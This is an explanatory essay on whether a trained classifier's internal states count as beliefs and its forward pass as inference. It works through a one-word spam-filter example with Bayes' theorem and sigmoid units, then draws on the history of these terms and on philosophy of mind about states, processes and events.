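# Can a trained classifier's internal states be called beliefs, or its running inference?

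## What a trained classifier computes, and how "inference" and "belief" came to describe it

A classifier is a computer system that assigns one of several labels to an input, usually by giving each label a probability. A spam filter, for example, labels each e-mail as spam or not spam. To build a trained classifier, engineers write a formula with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers using examples with known labels, so no programmer writes the sorting rule. Engineers call running the finished system on new input "inference", and in some branches of the field they call the probabilities inside such systems "beliefs".

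Both words have older uses in philosophy. Inference is drawing a conclusion from premises, as when someone sees wet streets and concludes that it has rained. Belief is, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) adopts this definition from Eric Schwitzgebel and applies it to both people and machines. Whether a trained classifier infers or believes anything in these senses depends partly on what inference and belief require, which philosophers dispute, and partly on what happens inside the classifier, which anyone can check with a pocket calculator if the classifier is small enough.

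### A filter with one input

Take a spam filter whose only input is whether the word "prize" occurs in a message. A fifth of all mail is spam. The word occurs in 40% of spam and in 2% of other mail. Among 1,000 typical messages the counts come out like this:

| | "prize" occurs | "prize" does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Other mail | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 96 | 904 | 1,000 |

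Of the 96 messages with the word, 80 (0.83) are spam. Of the 904 without it, 120 (0.13) are spam. Bayes' theorem gives the same figures without a table. Multiply the probability of the evidence (the word) under the hypothesis (spam) by the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, then divide by the overall probability of the evidence. For messages with the word, this is 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.096 = 0.83. The 0.20 is the prior, and the 0.83 is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

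A neural network with a single sigmoid unit can do this job too. The unit multiplies its input x (1 if the word occurs, 0 if not) by a weight w and adds a constant b, called the bias. It then puts the sum z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the bias is −1.88 and the weight is 3.49, the unit outputs 0.83 when the word occurs (z = 1.61) and 0.13 when it doesn't (z = −1.88).

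The match is exact apart from rounding, and the reason is easiest to see in odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The prior odds of spam are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The presence of "prize" has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.02 = 20, which raises the odds to 5. Its absence has a ratio of 0.60/0.98 = 0.61, which lowers them to 0.15. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the sigmoid function turns log odds back into a probability. The bias is the log odds of spam when the word is absent, ln 0.15 = −1.88 (using 0.153, the value before rounding). The log odds when it is present are ln 5 = 1.61, and the weight is the difference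 between the two, 3.49.

Each additional word adds a term to the sum. *Bayesian Learning* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, shows that the posterior of a two-label "naive Bayes" classifier is exactly the sigmoid of a weighted sum. "Naive" refers to the assumption that words occur independently of one another within spam and within other mail. Real text routinely violates that assumption, and then the best-fitting weights are no longer simple log ratios for individual words.

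### Why training leads to these numbers

Training sets the bias and the weight, so nobody has to work out the log odds by hand. It starts from arbitrary values and goes through labelled examples, scoring each output with a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. The usual choice for classifiers is the log loss. If q is the filter's output, the loss is −ln q when the message is spam and −ln(1 − q) when it is not. An output of 0.99 on an innocent message gives a loss of about 4.6, while an output of 0.5 gives about 0.69 whether or not the message is spam.

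Now consider all the messages with the same input, and let p be the share of them that are spam. The average loss on these messages is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its derivative is

dL/dq = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the average loss is lowest when q equals p. For messages with "prize", where p is 0.83, the average loss is 0.45 at an output of 0.83, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.78 at an overconfident 0.99.

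Training finds the lowest loss in small steps, each moving the weight and bias in the direction that reduces the loss. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford show that, for a sigmoid unit, the slope that guides each step is the output minus the label, times the input. If the output is too high for the label, the step adjusts the weight and bias to lower it, and if the output is too low, to raise it. The same notes show that the loss has only one minimum, so training cannot get stuck at a worse one.

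Lecture slides from CERN (2023) derive the log loss in the opposite direction, starting from the aim of bringing a model's output as close as possible to the true posterior, averaged over the data. Measuring that distance would require knowing the posterior, but the only part of it that the model can affect is the average log loss, which can be estimated from labelled examples.

Whether a classifier's output can be read as a probability depends on the loss used in training as well as on the formula, though. *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, makes the general point that the choice of loss determines which statistic of the label the model predicts. Squared error leads to the mean, and if spam counts as 1 and other mail as 0, the mean for messages with "prize" is again 0.83. Absolute error leads to the median, which is 1 wherever most of the messages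 are spam. A filter trained on the same mail with absolute error would therefore move towards 1 for every message with "prize" and towards 0 for every message without it. It would still compute the same sigmoid of the same sum, and its outputs would still lie between 0 and 1, but they could not be read as the probability of spam.

One of several reasons real networks miss the target is that the formula may be too simple. Course notes from the University of Washington give the standard example, in which there are two yes-or-no inputs and the label is 1 exactly when they differ. No single line separates the two labels. If the four input combinations are equally common, a single sigmoid unit does best by outputting 0.5 for all of them, although the true frequencies are 0 and 1. Adding a layer of units between input and output removes this limit but creates a loss surface with many minima.

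The training data may also be too limited. A sample of 100 messages will contain only about ten with the word "prize", and seven of those, or all ten, could easily be spam. If all ten are spam, the log loss keeps falling as the output climbs towards 1, and the weight grows for as long as training lasts. The shortage is worse with photographs or paragraphs, because hardly any input occurs twice. With no identical cases to count, the output for a new input depends on how the fitted formula carries over from similar ones. Training also stops after a finite number of noisy steps, near a minimum but not at it. The frequencies can also change after training. If spammers stop using the word "prize", the weight stays at 3.49. Engineers call the match between a system's probabilities and the actual frequencies its calibration, and they have to measure it for each network.

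### From two labels to a vocabulary

A classifier with more than two labels computes one score for each label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. With two labels, softmax gives the same result as the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, so lecture slides from New York University suggest "softmax linear regression" as a name for the whole method. As with two labels, the average log loss is lowest when each label's probability equals its frequency for that input.

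A language model is a classifier of this kind. Its input is text, and its labels are tokens, the words and word fragments of a fixed vocabulary that may have tens of thousands of entries or more. For the input "The capital of France is", the network computes a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. To produce a longer text, a surrounding program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Nobody has to label the training examples by hand, since each token in a document serves as the correct label for the text before it. Developers of chat systems usually then train the model towards other targets, such as good ratings from human judges. The log-loss argument does not cover how that later training changes the probabilities.

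### What stays fixed and what changes

Weights are the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the network responds to any input. The spam filter's weights are 3.49 and −1.88, if we count the bias as a weight. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, such as the sum of 1.61 for a message with "prize". The output is the final result, here 0.83. A large network has billions of weights, and its units are arranged in layers, with the activations of one layer used as inputs to the next. A forward pass is one run from input to output with the weights unchanged.

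The output is usually then converted into a label. The simplest rule, described in course notes from Northeastern University, is to predict the positive label when the probability is at least 0.5 and the negative label otherwise. Under that rule, messages with outputs of 0.83 and 0.51 both go into the spam folder, and the difference between them is lost.

These distinctions matter because they show that more than one thing in the filter might be called a belief. The weight of 3.49 reflects something general, that "prize" is a sign of spam, and it stays in memory even when no mail arrives. In that respect it resembles what philosophers call a standing belief, which a person has even when thinking of something else. The activation of 1.61 concerns a single message and lasts for a tiny fraction of a second.

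"Inference" could also refer to more than one process. Training produces two numbers from thousands of labelled messages. A forward pass takes one message and produces one probability, without changing those two numbers. Either process could be described as drawing a conclusion from evidence, and some fields have called training inference while others have used the word for the forward pass.

### How "inference" came to mean running a model

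In statistics, inference usually means reasoning from data to the unknown quantities behind them. Estimating from a sample of mail how often "prize" occurs in spam is statistical inference, so a statistician would say that a spam filter's inference happens during training. An earlier edition of Dive into Deep Learning therefore calls the deep-learning usage "somewhat of a misnomer" and a common source of confusion between practitioners and statisticians.

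Statisticians disagree about how much the word "inference" implies. Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern hypothesis testing, spoke of "rules of inductive behavior", rules for acting on data that keep the error rate low over many uses, whatever the user believes about the case at hand. A spam filter is close to being such a rule. Cosma Shalizi remarks in his notebook *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* (1999) that Neyman's approach is probably not very good methodology but "has the makings of excellent robotics".

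Probabilistic inference is a different operation that starts from a model of how things are related and uses something observed to compute the probability of something unobserved. In the calculation with Bayes' theorem above, the three percentages are the model, the word is observed, and whether the message is spam is unobserved. The blog post *Learning vs Inference* (2017) says that Bayesians use "inference" to mean computing a posterior, while "the deep learning crowd" uses it to mean making a prediction.

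That last usage drops nearly all the conditions for calling something "inference". Google Cloud, explaining its chips for neural networks, uses "inference" to mean running a trained network to classify data or estimate missing or future values. A UC Davis glossary for readers who know statistics pairs "prediction" with "inference" and "model fitting" with "learning". Even people in the field are unsure how this came about. Eric Ma (2020), in *With what symbols do you write thermodynamic equations?*, asked how people in deep learning had come to use "inference" to mean "prediction" and answered that he had no idea.

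It is plausible, though only a conjecture, that engineers began calling a forward pass "inference" because of classifiers like the spam filter. If training with log loss has gone well, the filter's forward pass gives roughly the posterior that probabilistic inference would give, so it is natural to use the same name for both. The name has since spread to systems for which this reason does not hold. Engineers say "inference" when they use a linear formula to compute a house's price from its floor area and age, although the calculation involves no hypothesis or posterior. They would also use the word for the spam filter if it were trained with absolute error. The word is therefore no evidence that a system computes a posterior, let alone that it draws a conclusion from premises, so "run-time inference" is a safer term for the engineers' sense.

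### How "belief" came to mean a probability

The use of "belief" is easier to trace. Many Bayesian statisticians read a probability as a degree of belief, or what philosophers call a credence. *Between the Booms*, a history column in the magazine Communications of the ACM, describes how this reading naturally suited artificial intelligence researchers' interest in knowledge and reasoning. Early AI systems mostly worked with statements that were either true or false. Some of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, attached rough measures of confidence to their conclusions. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), the computer scientist Judea Pearl complained of their "ad-hoc belief propagation rules", so the phrase was already available. He proposed to express beliefs as probabilities and to let Bayes' theorem govern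 how they spread. He started from the odds formula that yields the filter's bias and weight.

Pearl (1986) developed the idea fully in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*. He observed that, in principle, drawing an inference from observations just means computing the probabilities of some hypotheses given the evidence. But a complete table of probabilities for n yes-or-no propositions needs 2^n entries, and people do not seem to reason with such tables. To model human reasoning, he proposed a graph in which each node stands for a proposition or variable and each link carries the conditional probabilities that connect two neighbours. Each node keeps separate records of the support it gets from its causes and from its effects, multiplies them, and passes messages to its neighbours until the values stop changing. Keeping the records separate prevents a hypothesis and its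 evidence from endlessly strengthening each other.

Pearl's example is a murder trial with three suspects. Before the fingerprint report, the other testimony gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 of having been the last to hold the weapon. The laboratory's report supports the three in the proportions 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. Multiplying term by term and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives 0.676, 0.254 and 0.07. If a second laboratory reports 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, the first suspect's probability drops to 0.516. Pearl called such a value BEL and defined it as the probability of a proposition given all the data received so far. He kept these changing values strictly separate from the fixed probabilities on the links, much as one keeps activations separate from weights. Pearl's *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* added belief "commitments", the outright acceptance of a set of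 hypotheses as the best explanation of the evidence. This is closer to what happens when a filter moves a message to the spam folder.

Pearl explained that the names "belief network" and "Bayesian network" emphasised that the numbers came from judgment and were probabilistic. In a typical application, an expert supplied the numbers, and the network computed what followed from the expert's judgments and the evidence. "Belief" could therefore be taken literally, as the expert's belief. A trained network has no expert supplying its numbers in this way. In systems fitted to large bodies of data, according to the column in Communications of the ACM, the weights have "no documented correspondence to specific pieces of knowledge". The spam filter is an exception only because it handles a single word.

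Using Bayes' theorem does not make a probability a degree of belief either. Lecture slides from LMU Munich (2024) derive class probabilities with Bayes' formula but still describe the analysis as frequentist, meaning that it treats probabilities as frequencies. The filter's 0.83 is likewise a frequency, 80 messages out of 96. Someone could hold a credence of 0.83 because of that count, but the count doesn't depend on anyone holding that credence.

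"Belief" became a standard term despite these reservations, and Ma and Valton list examples from Pearl's networks to the "deep belief networks" of the 2000s. They also cite the computer scientist Don Perlis, who says that, from a programmer's point of view, a belief is "a piece of data that has a truth value" and that an agent can use in its reasoning. Ma and Valton, an ethicist of belief and a machine learning scientist, did not fully agree on what beliefs in machine learning are. One of them holds that they are probability distributions. The other asks what the distributions are about, and thinks the answer must be propositions, such as that a certain patient has typhus. They argue that "belief" applies to both people and machines, but add that little in their paper would change if one spoke of "belief-like states" instead. That wording would suit their purpose of asking what moral standards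 such states should meet, but it leaves open whether the states are beliefs.

### Fact or convention

The UC Davis glossary also lists "bias" as the machine learning term for what statisticians call the intercept. The spam filter has a bias of −1.88, but this doesn't mean it is prejudiced. The word labels a constant in a formula and could be replaced by any other without losing information. If "inference" and "belief" are labels of the same sort, then saying that a filter infers, or believes that a message is spam, only means that it ran and produced a number.

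The alternative is that the words describe a fact beyond the arithmetic, namely that some state in the system really is a belief, or some process in it really is an inference. We know all of the spam filter's arithmetic, so people who disagree about whether it believes or infers can't be disagreeing about a hidden component. They must disagree about what believing and inferring require, and about whether to look for them in the two numbers that stay in memory, the brief computation that uses them, or the longer training process that changed them.

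## States and processes in philosophy of mind and in computing

The spam filter keeps its weights for months but each activation for only a moment. This difference matters because belief and inference also relate to time differently. People have beliefs, often for decades, whereas drawing a conclusion seems more like something they do, although philosophers dispute whether it takes any time. Philosophers of mind classify these as states, processes or events. Computer scientists use "state" and "process" in different senses, so someone who calls a network's internal state a belief may be confusing two meanings of "state".

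### What grammar shows

If someone asks what you are doing with a restaurant bill, you can answer "I'm adding it up" but not "I'm believing that it's wrong", even if you do believe it. Zeno Vendler, whose 1957 paper on verbs and time started much of the later discussion, explained the difference by phases. Adding up a bill has successive phases, such as the starters and then the main courses, and the progressive form ("is adding") places someone in the middle of them. Believing and knowing have no phases. *The Language of Time*, a collection of readings on the subject, marks "John is knowing" with an asterisk, which linguists use for forms that sound wrong to speakers.

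"Was adding" and "added" differ in aspect. Tense concerns when something happens, while aspect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014), concerns its internal make-up, such as whether it is complete or still going on. Vendler and Anthony Kenny used a test of completeness that goes back to Aristotle, which asks whether "it is happening" implies "it has happened". Stout (1997), in *Processes*, illustrates the test with comets. A comet that is hurtling through space has already hurtled through space, but one that is hurtling into the sun has not yet hurtled into the sun, and never will if something deflects it. Vendler called an open-ended happening an "activity", one with a built-in finish an "accomplishment", and one that occurs at an instant, such as finding a pen or crossing a border, an "achievement".

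Believing, unlike crossing a street, has no end point that a person can fail to reach. Marcus, in *Why There Are No Token States*, points out that "Jones was crossing the street" can be true even if Jones never crossed it, because a bull trampled him halfway. But if Jones was believing that the end was nigh, then he has believed it, whatever interrupted him.

Alexander Mourelatos noticed that whether a sentence reports a process or an event depends on its form as well as its verb. Steward (2018) sets out his reasoning in *Occurrent States*. Someone who was running a mile for half an hour was running a mile during every part of that half-hour, so "was running a mile" reports a process. Someone who ran a mile in half an hour did not run a mile in any shorter part of it, so "ran a mile" reports an event. *Events, processes, and states* (Mourelatos 1978) defines events as occurrences that can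 be counted. "Mary capsized the boat" means that there was at least one capsizing, and there may have been three. By this standard, the spam filter's forward pass is a process while it is going on and an event once it has finished.

States resemble processes in that both go on throughout their periods. If Anna loved Ben from January to June, she loved him at every instant in between, and if she was running from noon to one, she was running throughout that hour. The philosopher Barry Taylor objected that running is not the same at every moment, because a foot is going up at one moment and coming down at the next. He compared running to fruit cake, since a single sultana from the cake isn't fruit cake. Steward answers that Vendler's claim was only about what such statements imply. "She was running from noon to one" still implies "she was running at ten past twelve", however different the movements.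 So believing and running both go on throughout their periods, but running differs in having phases.

Grammar can mislead us about the difference between states and processes, because a verb such as "think" can have two uses. Marcus observes that if you ask a man how many times he has thought that his grandmother needs glasses, he will count the times it occurred to him. If you ask what he thinks about her eyesight, he will give an opinion that he may have held for years without ever dwelling on it.

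### Standing beliefs and occurrent thoughts

The two uses of "think" match a distinction that philosophers draw between standing and occurrent mental states. Someone who believes that cheese comes from milk keeps that standing belief even in dreamless sleep. When the same person thinks of that fact at breakfast, the thought is occurrent.

Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, complains that philosophers often appeal to this distinction but have never explained it in much detail. They tend to assume either that occurrent states are conscious states, or that they are manifestations of dispositions, as a sugar lump's dissolving manifests its solubility. Bartlett rejects both accounts and proposes that occurrent states are active states. If "occurrent" means "conscious", nothing in the spam filter is occurrent unless the filter is conscious. If it means "active", whether the filter has occurrent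 states depends largely on what counts as activity. The sum of 1.61 is active in the sense that it is about to affect the output, but nothing need be happening inside the memory cell that holds it.

In *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States*, Bartlett uses the idea of activity to challenge functionalism, the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. A purely abstract role specifies which states lead to which. Bartlett argues that if an occurrent state must also have activity within it, functionalists can accommodate such states only if they stop defining mental states by abstract roles alone.

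It is unclear whether anything can be both occurrent and a state, but Matthew Soteriou argued in a 2013 book that some conscious states are both. He started from Brian O'Shaughnessy's observation that experience constantly renews itself, even for someone gazing at a motionless scene, whereas knowing that 9 and 5 make 14 simply continues. Yet to describe an experience, we have to say how things seem to the person, and that is a state. For example, nobody has a headache unless a sensation is occurring, but we say what kind of sensation it is by saying that the person has a headache. Soteriou concluded that the state and the event depend on each other.

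He then considered someone who stares at an object that suddenly vanishes. She sees the object there at each instant before it vanishes and sees it gone at each instant after, but she never sees both at the same instant. If her state over the whole period were just the sum of her states at each instant, it would not include seeing the object disappear. Soteriou's solution was that some conscious states, which he calls occurrent states, hold over a period, but not because they hold at each instant within it.

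Steward accepts that the period comes first but sees no reason to call the state occurrent. A state can depend on a process and still be a state. A liquid stays at 85 degrees Celsius only because its molecules keep moving, yet being at 85 degrees doesn't itself unfold. For every process, there is a state of being engaged in it. While Arthur is reading, he is at every instant in the state of being engaged in reading. Likewise, the person who sees the object vanish is, for a short time around the disappearance, in the state of being engaged in watching it vanish.

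Steward accepts nearly everything in Soteriou's account except the label, so they disagree less than they appear to. Two of her points matter more for classifiers. First, anything undergoing a process is in the state of being engaged in that process. A filter halfway through its sum is therefore in the state of being engaged in computing, but this is no evidence that it believes anything. Second, Steward extends the priority of the period to ordinary belief. She asks whether someone could believe that Beijing is the capital of China for a single instant, and what would make that true. Knowledge, at least, has to be connected with a person's abilities and history, which a single instant cannot contain.

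### Can beliefs be counted?

If Marcus crosses Columbus Avenue twice in one day, philosophers say that there are two tokens, or particular cases, of one type of event. Many of them describe beliefs in the same way. On this view, Anna's belief that it is raining is a particular item inside her, perhaps identical with a particular condition of her brain, and it causally affects other items. In *The Ontology of Mind* (1997), Steward calls this picture of states as event-like particulars a serious mistake and argues for dropping token states altogether.

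One of Steward's reasons is that states do not occur and have no parts spread out in time, unlike a street-crossing, which has a beginning and an end. Chuard quotes her on this and objects to the underlying assumption that only events can have such parts. Marcus reaches Steward's conclusion by arguing that particular things can be counted, whereas about a state we ask "for how long?" and not "how many?". We don't ask, for example, how many believings of a proposition Jones had last year.

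One could reply that we sometimes count states. Jell-O that was liquid on Monday, set on Tuesday and melted on Wednesday has been liquid twice. Marcus answers that we are counting the times it became liquid, which are events. That explains where our ordinary rule for counting comes from, but someone could still introduce a technical term for an unbroken stretch of liquidity and count those stretches. Marcus's argument is strongest against people who assume that a belief is already a countable thing and then ask which physical thing it is.

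Someone who gives up token states must still explain how beliefs can matter to what people do. 周 (2000), in *心靈之形上學*, a master's thesis about Steward's book, traces the problem to a picture of causation as a network of items acting on one another. On Steward's diagnosis, people who hold this picture treat states as particular things and assume that whatever is relevant to a causal explanation does the causing. But a bridge may collapse because it was weak, although its weakness was not a separate thing that pushed it. In the same way, Anna may take an umbrella because she believes that it is raining, even if her belief is not an item that moved her arm.

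### Processes and interruption

A similar question is whether a process is anything more than the series of its stages. Stout argues that it is. Suppose the police arrest a man who is walking to the shop. Before the arrest he was walking to the shop, exactly as he would have been if he had got there. The arrest interrupted his walk to the shop. It did not interrupt the series of stages up to the arrest, because that series was complete, or the longer series ending at the shop, because that series never existed. So the walk is neither of these series.

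Stout separates a process from the corresponding event for the same reason. Suppose an apple is decaying when someone puts it in a deep-freeze. The freezing does not change what was happening beforehand, but it changes what happened in the end. He compares a process and the completed event to a human being and its life.

Stout admits that the interruption argument doesn't rule out a weaker view, that a process is a flexible structure of stages and could have had more or fewer of them, much as a body could have had different cells. He objects that a structure of stages never exists all at once, since on Monday only its Monday part exists. But a process persists as an object does, and the same decaying that was happening on Monday is happening on Tuesday. On his view, processes go through stages but don't consist of them. Gareth Evans had held instead that when we meet a process again, we meet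 another part of it. Stout's case rests largely on how odd it sounds to say that only part of what is happening is happening now, and a philosopher who distrusts arguments from wording will find it weak.

If he is right, the test of completeness needs careful wording, because a belief and a process are both present as a whole at every moment. Unlike a belief, though, a process such as walking to the shop can be present as a whole and still be unfinished.

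### Programs, runs, machine states and traces

In computing, "state" and "process" are among the terms for different aspects of the same activity. A program is a list of instructions, which can stay on a disk for years without being run. A process, or run, is an execution of a program on a particular machine, starting at a particular time. One program can have several runs at once, as when a mail server starts four copies of its filter to keep up with incoming mail.

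A machine state is everything in memory at a given step, including a record of which instruction comes next. The state and any new input together determine what the machine does next. A trace is the full sequence of machine states in a run.

An operating system can pause a process, save its machine state and resume it an hour later. The trace shows no gap because it records the order of the steps but not their duration. A user can also stop a run for good after two of its five steps. The two-step trace is then complete and the five-step trace never existed, so the user interrupted neither. The user did interrupt the run, so the run is not its trace, by the same argument Stout makes about the shop.

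### One function, three procedures

We can also describe a program by the function it computes, which pairs each possible input with an output. The spam filter's function has two pairs, "prize" with 0.83 and no "prize" with 0.13. This description leaves out the program's procedure, which is how it gets from the input to the output.

At least three procedures compute this function. A program can store the three percentages (20% of mail is spam, and "prize" occurs in 40% of spam and 2% of other mail) and apply Bayes' theorem to each message. It can use the trained unit with its weight of 3.49 and its bias of −1.88. Or it can store the two answers in a table and look up the right one. For a message that contains "prize", the traces look like this:

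| Step | Bayes' theorem | Trained unit | Two-row table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 | 3.49 × 1 = 3.49 | Read the row for "prize": 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 3.49 − 1.88 = 1.61 | |
| 3 | 0.08 + 0.016 = 0.096 | e^−1.61 = 0.20 | |
| 4 | 0.08 / 0.096 = 0.83 | 1 + 0.20 = 1.20 | |
| 5 | | 1 / 1.20 = 0.83 | |

The three programs give indistinguishable outputs but have no intermediate number in common. For example, the Bayes program computes the fraction of all mail that is spam containing "prize" (0.08), which appears in neither of the other two.

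The programs also differ in what it takes to update them. Suppose spam rises from a fifth of all mail to half. In the Bayes program, an engineer changes one stored number from 0.20 to 0.50. In the trained unit, the engineer also needs to change only one number, the bias, which is the sum of −1.39 for the prior odds of spam and −0.49 for the absence of "prize". At even odds the prior's part is 0, so the bias becomes −0.49, while the weight stays at 3.49. In the table, the engineer must change both answers, to 0.95 and 0.38.

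Suppose instead that a lottery company starts sending legitimate newsletters, and the share of other mail containing "prize" rises from 2% to 10%. The Bayes program again needs one change. The trained unit needs two, because the word's presence is now weaker evidence of spam and its absence is slightly weaker evidence against it. Its weight falls to 1.79 and its bias rises to −1.79. The Bayes program stores each fact about the mail separately, the unit stores mixtures of those facts, and the table stores only results. Training adjusts the unit's numbers without any indication of which fact has changed, but it would also reach the new values given enough new mail.

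These differences exist only relative to a level of description. The unit's third step, e^−1.61, is a single operation in the table above, but a chip may carry it out as a dozen multiplications and additions. The steps in a trace therefore depend on which operations are treated as basic, so philosophers who count steps in a machine's reasoning have to say which level they mean.

The claim that a classifier "applies Bayes' theorem" can be about the function it computes or the procedure it uses. All three programs compute the function given by the theorem, but only one does so by multiplying the prior by the likelihood. Whether a lookup in a two-row table could be an inference depends on whether inference is defined by which conclusions a system gives for which evidence, or by how it gets from the evidence to the conclusions.

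### Layers and loops

Diagrams of neural networks usually show the layers from left to right or from bottom to top. This order shows only which calculations depend on which, not exactly when they happen or how long they take. A unit in layer 2 uses activations from layer 1, so those must be calculated first. Units in the same layer do not depend on each other, so a chip can compute them all together or one after another. A forward pass through a small network might take a few microseconds on a chip, or a weekend with pencil and paper and a long break between layers, but the weights, activations and output would be the same.

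Even the number of layers may be a fact about the procedure and not about the function. If one layer triples its input and the next doubles it, a single layer that multiplies by 6 computes the same function. Engineers put a nonlinear operation such as the sigmoid between layers because any stack of layers without one would be equivalent to a single layer.

A recurrent network contains a loop, in which the activation from one step is part of the input to the next. The simplest kind has one unit that takes half of its previous activation and adds the new input. If it starts at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, its activations are 1, 0.5 and 1.25. Unrolling the loop produces three copies of the unit, stacked as layers. The first layer adds the first input to half the starting value, and each later layer adds the next input to half the activation of the layer below. The activations are again 1,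 0.5 and 1.25. Engineers rely on this equivalence to train recurrent networks, because it lets them adjust the weights with the same method they use for layered networks.

The two networks do the same arithmetic but differ in what persists. The loop has one unit whose activation changes twice, while the stack has three units with one activation each. A philosopher looking for something that persists while its beliefs change can find a candidate in the loop, but the stack has only separate units with different activations. The loop can also keep running for as long as inputs arrive, whereas the stack has a fixed height and needs another copy of the unit for a fourth input.

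### What a language model keeps between tokens

Generating text with a language model also involves a loop. Most current models have no loop inside a forward pass, but a surrounding program runs the network again after each new token. The weights stay the same between runs, and the text grows.

In principle nothing else needs to survive. Someone could shut down the computer after each token, copy the text to another machine with the same weights and continue there. In practice this would waste a lot of computation. Suppose the text had 1,000 tokens and the program has just added one more. To compute probabilities for the next token, the network needs activations for all 1,001 positions. Those for the first 1,000 are the same as before, because in these models the activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position. So the program saves, or caches, the activations that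 later positions will use, and computes new ones only for position 1,001.

The cache speeds up the work without adding information. If the program deletes it, the network can rebuild it from the text and the weights, with at most tiny rounding differences. The text doesn't include the probabilities. If the model gave one word a probability of 0.67 and another 0.24, and the program picked the second, only the second word enters the text. Anyone with the weights could run the network again to find out that the first word had the higher probability.

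So there are two reasonable answers to what persists between tokens. We can include the cached activations, because the next forward pass uses them, or list only the text and the weights, which are enough for that pass to give the same result.

### Matching the two vocabularies

The table below uses "state", "process" and "event" in the philosophers' sense in the right-hand column only.

| | In computing | In philosophy of mind |
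|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stored data, the same in every machine state of a run and on disk between runs | Having these weights is a state of the system, which lasts and has no phases |
| One layer's activations | Part of the machine state for a few steps, until other numbers overwrite them | Having these activations is a brief state, and coming to have them is an event |
| A forward pass | A run, or part of one, with a trace | A process while it is going on, and a countable event once it has finished |
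| An output | A value in the last machine state of a forward pass | Producing it is an achievement, an event without duration |
| A long run of outputs | The results of many forward passes, in one process or several | A series of events, possible evidence of a standing state, and part of believing itself if believing is an activity |

Philosophy of mind and computing differ most seriously in how they use the word "state". In computing, a state is a snapshot. Machine state 3 of the trained unit's run, for example, includes the number 0.20, and that state can occur at one step and never again. A belief is a condition that lasts. A computing state can also last, as when a turnstile stays locked all night, but it doesn't have to.

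A machine state also covers everything in memory at once, whereas a belief is one of many that a person has at the same time. A lasting condition corresponds to a feature shared by a whole series of machine states. For example, the filter's weight for "prize" is above zero in every machine state of every run until someone retrains the filter, so having that weight above zero is a state in the philosophers' sense.

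Snapshots are also easy to count, since a trace numbers them. A list of activations in snapshot 4,017 is a particular, which an engineer can copy, delete or overwrite. If Steward and Marcus are right, a belief is not a particular, so the list cannot be the belief that the message is spam. On their view, the most one could say is that the system believes the message is spam because it has those activations.

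The two fields also differ in how they use "process", but in another way. An operating system lists a spam filter as a process even while the filter is waiting for mail and executing no instructions. In Vendler's terms, the waiting filter is only in a state of readiness, because its waiting has no phases.

Whether a state is a belief depends less on how long it lasts than on what that time contains. The sum of 1.61 exists for some microseconds, which is a period rather than an instant, so Steward's doubt about believing something for a single instant doesn't apply to it. But her reason was that knowledge has to connect with a person's abilities and past experiences. The sum's only connections of that kind run through the weights, which determined its value and existed before the message arrived. Anyone who calls the sum a belief therefore has to decide whether the believer is the filter during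 those microseconds or the filter over the months in which its weights stay the same.

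## The case that classifying is inferring

The usual starting point for the claim that classifiers infer is the view of the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz (1821–1894) that people see by drawing conclusions without being aware of it. For example, people usually see at a glance how big a distant object is, even though the angle it spans in the visual field doesn't determine its size. A post that spans one degree is about 17 centimetres tall if it is 10 metres away, but 35 centimetres tall if it is 20 metres away. *Perception as Unconscious Inference* (Hatfield, 2001) traces this problem back to Ptolemy in the second century. Around 1030, Alhazen attributed the perception of size to a faculty of judgement that combines angle with distance so quickly and habitually that nobody notices.

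### Helmholtz's premises and his doubt

Helmholtz, in *The Facts of Perception* (1878), described such an inference as a syllogism, an argument that applies a general rule (the major premise) to a particular case (the minor premise). The rule is built up from past sense impressions that the person has long since forgotten, and it need not be a sentence that anyone could state. A new sense impression supplies the particular case. He compared this to learning a first language. A child learns what words mean from examples of their use, and as an adult understands them without effort and without knowing which examples they learned from.

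A trained classifier fits this description well. The spam filter learned its weight of 3.49 from thousands of labelled messages, and it keeps no copy of them. A new message is the particular case. On this view, an inference needs both the weights, which last for months, and the activations, which last for microseconds, so we don't have to choose between them.

Helmholtz was unsure how literally to take the word "inference". In his *Treatise on Physiological Optics* he noted that a conclusion in the ordinary sense is an act of conscious thought, while the ones he described in perception were unconscious. He was confident only that the results were similar, and he allowed that people might always doubt whether the mental activities were similar too. By 1878 he had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference" because Schopenhauer's followers used it for an idea he thought obscure and unjustified,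 and he didn't want readers to confuse the two.

Anyone who claims that a classifier literally infers has to say something about how it reaches its results, because getting results similar to those of inference is not enough. A two-row table gives the same results as a program that applies Bayes' theorem, and few people would say that the table reasons. Hatfield asks theorists who mean "inference" literally to describe the premises, say how they come to be there, and explain how the system gets from them to a conclusion. Some psychologists avoided this task by claiming only that perception is "like inference".

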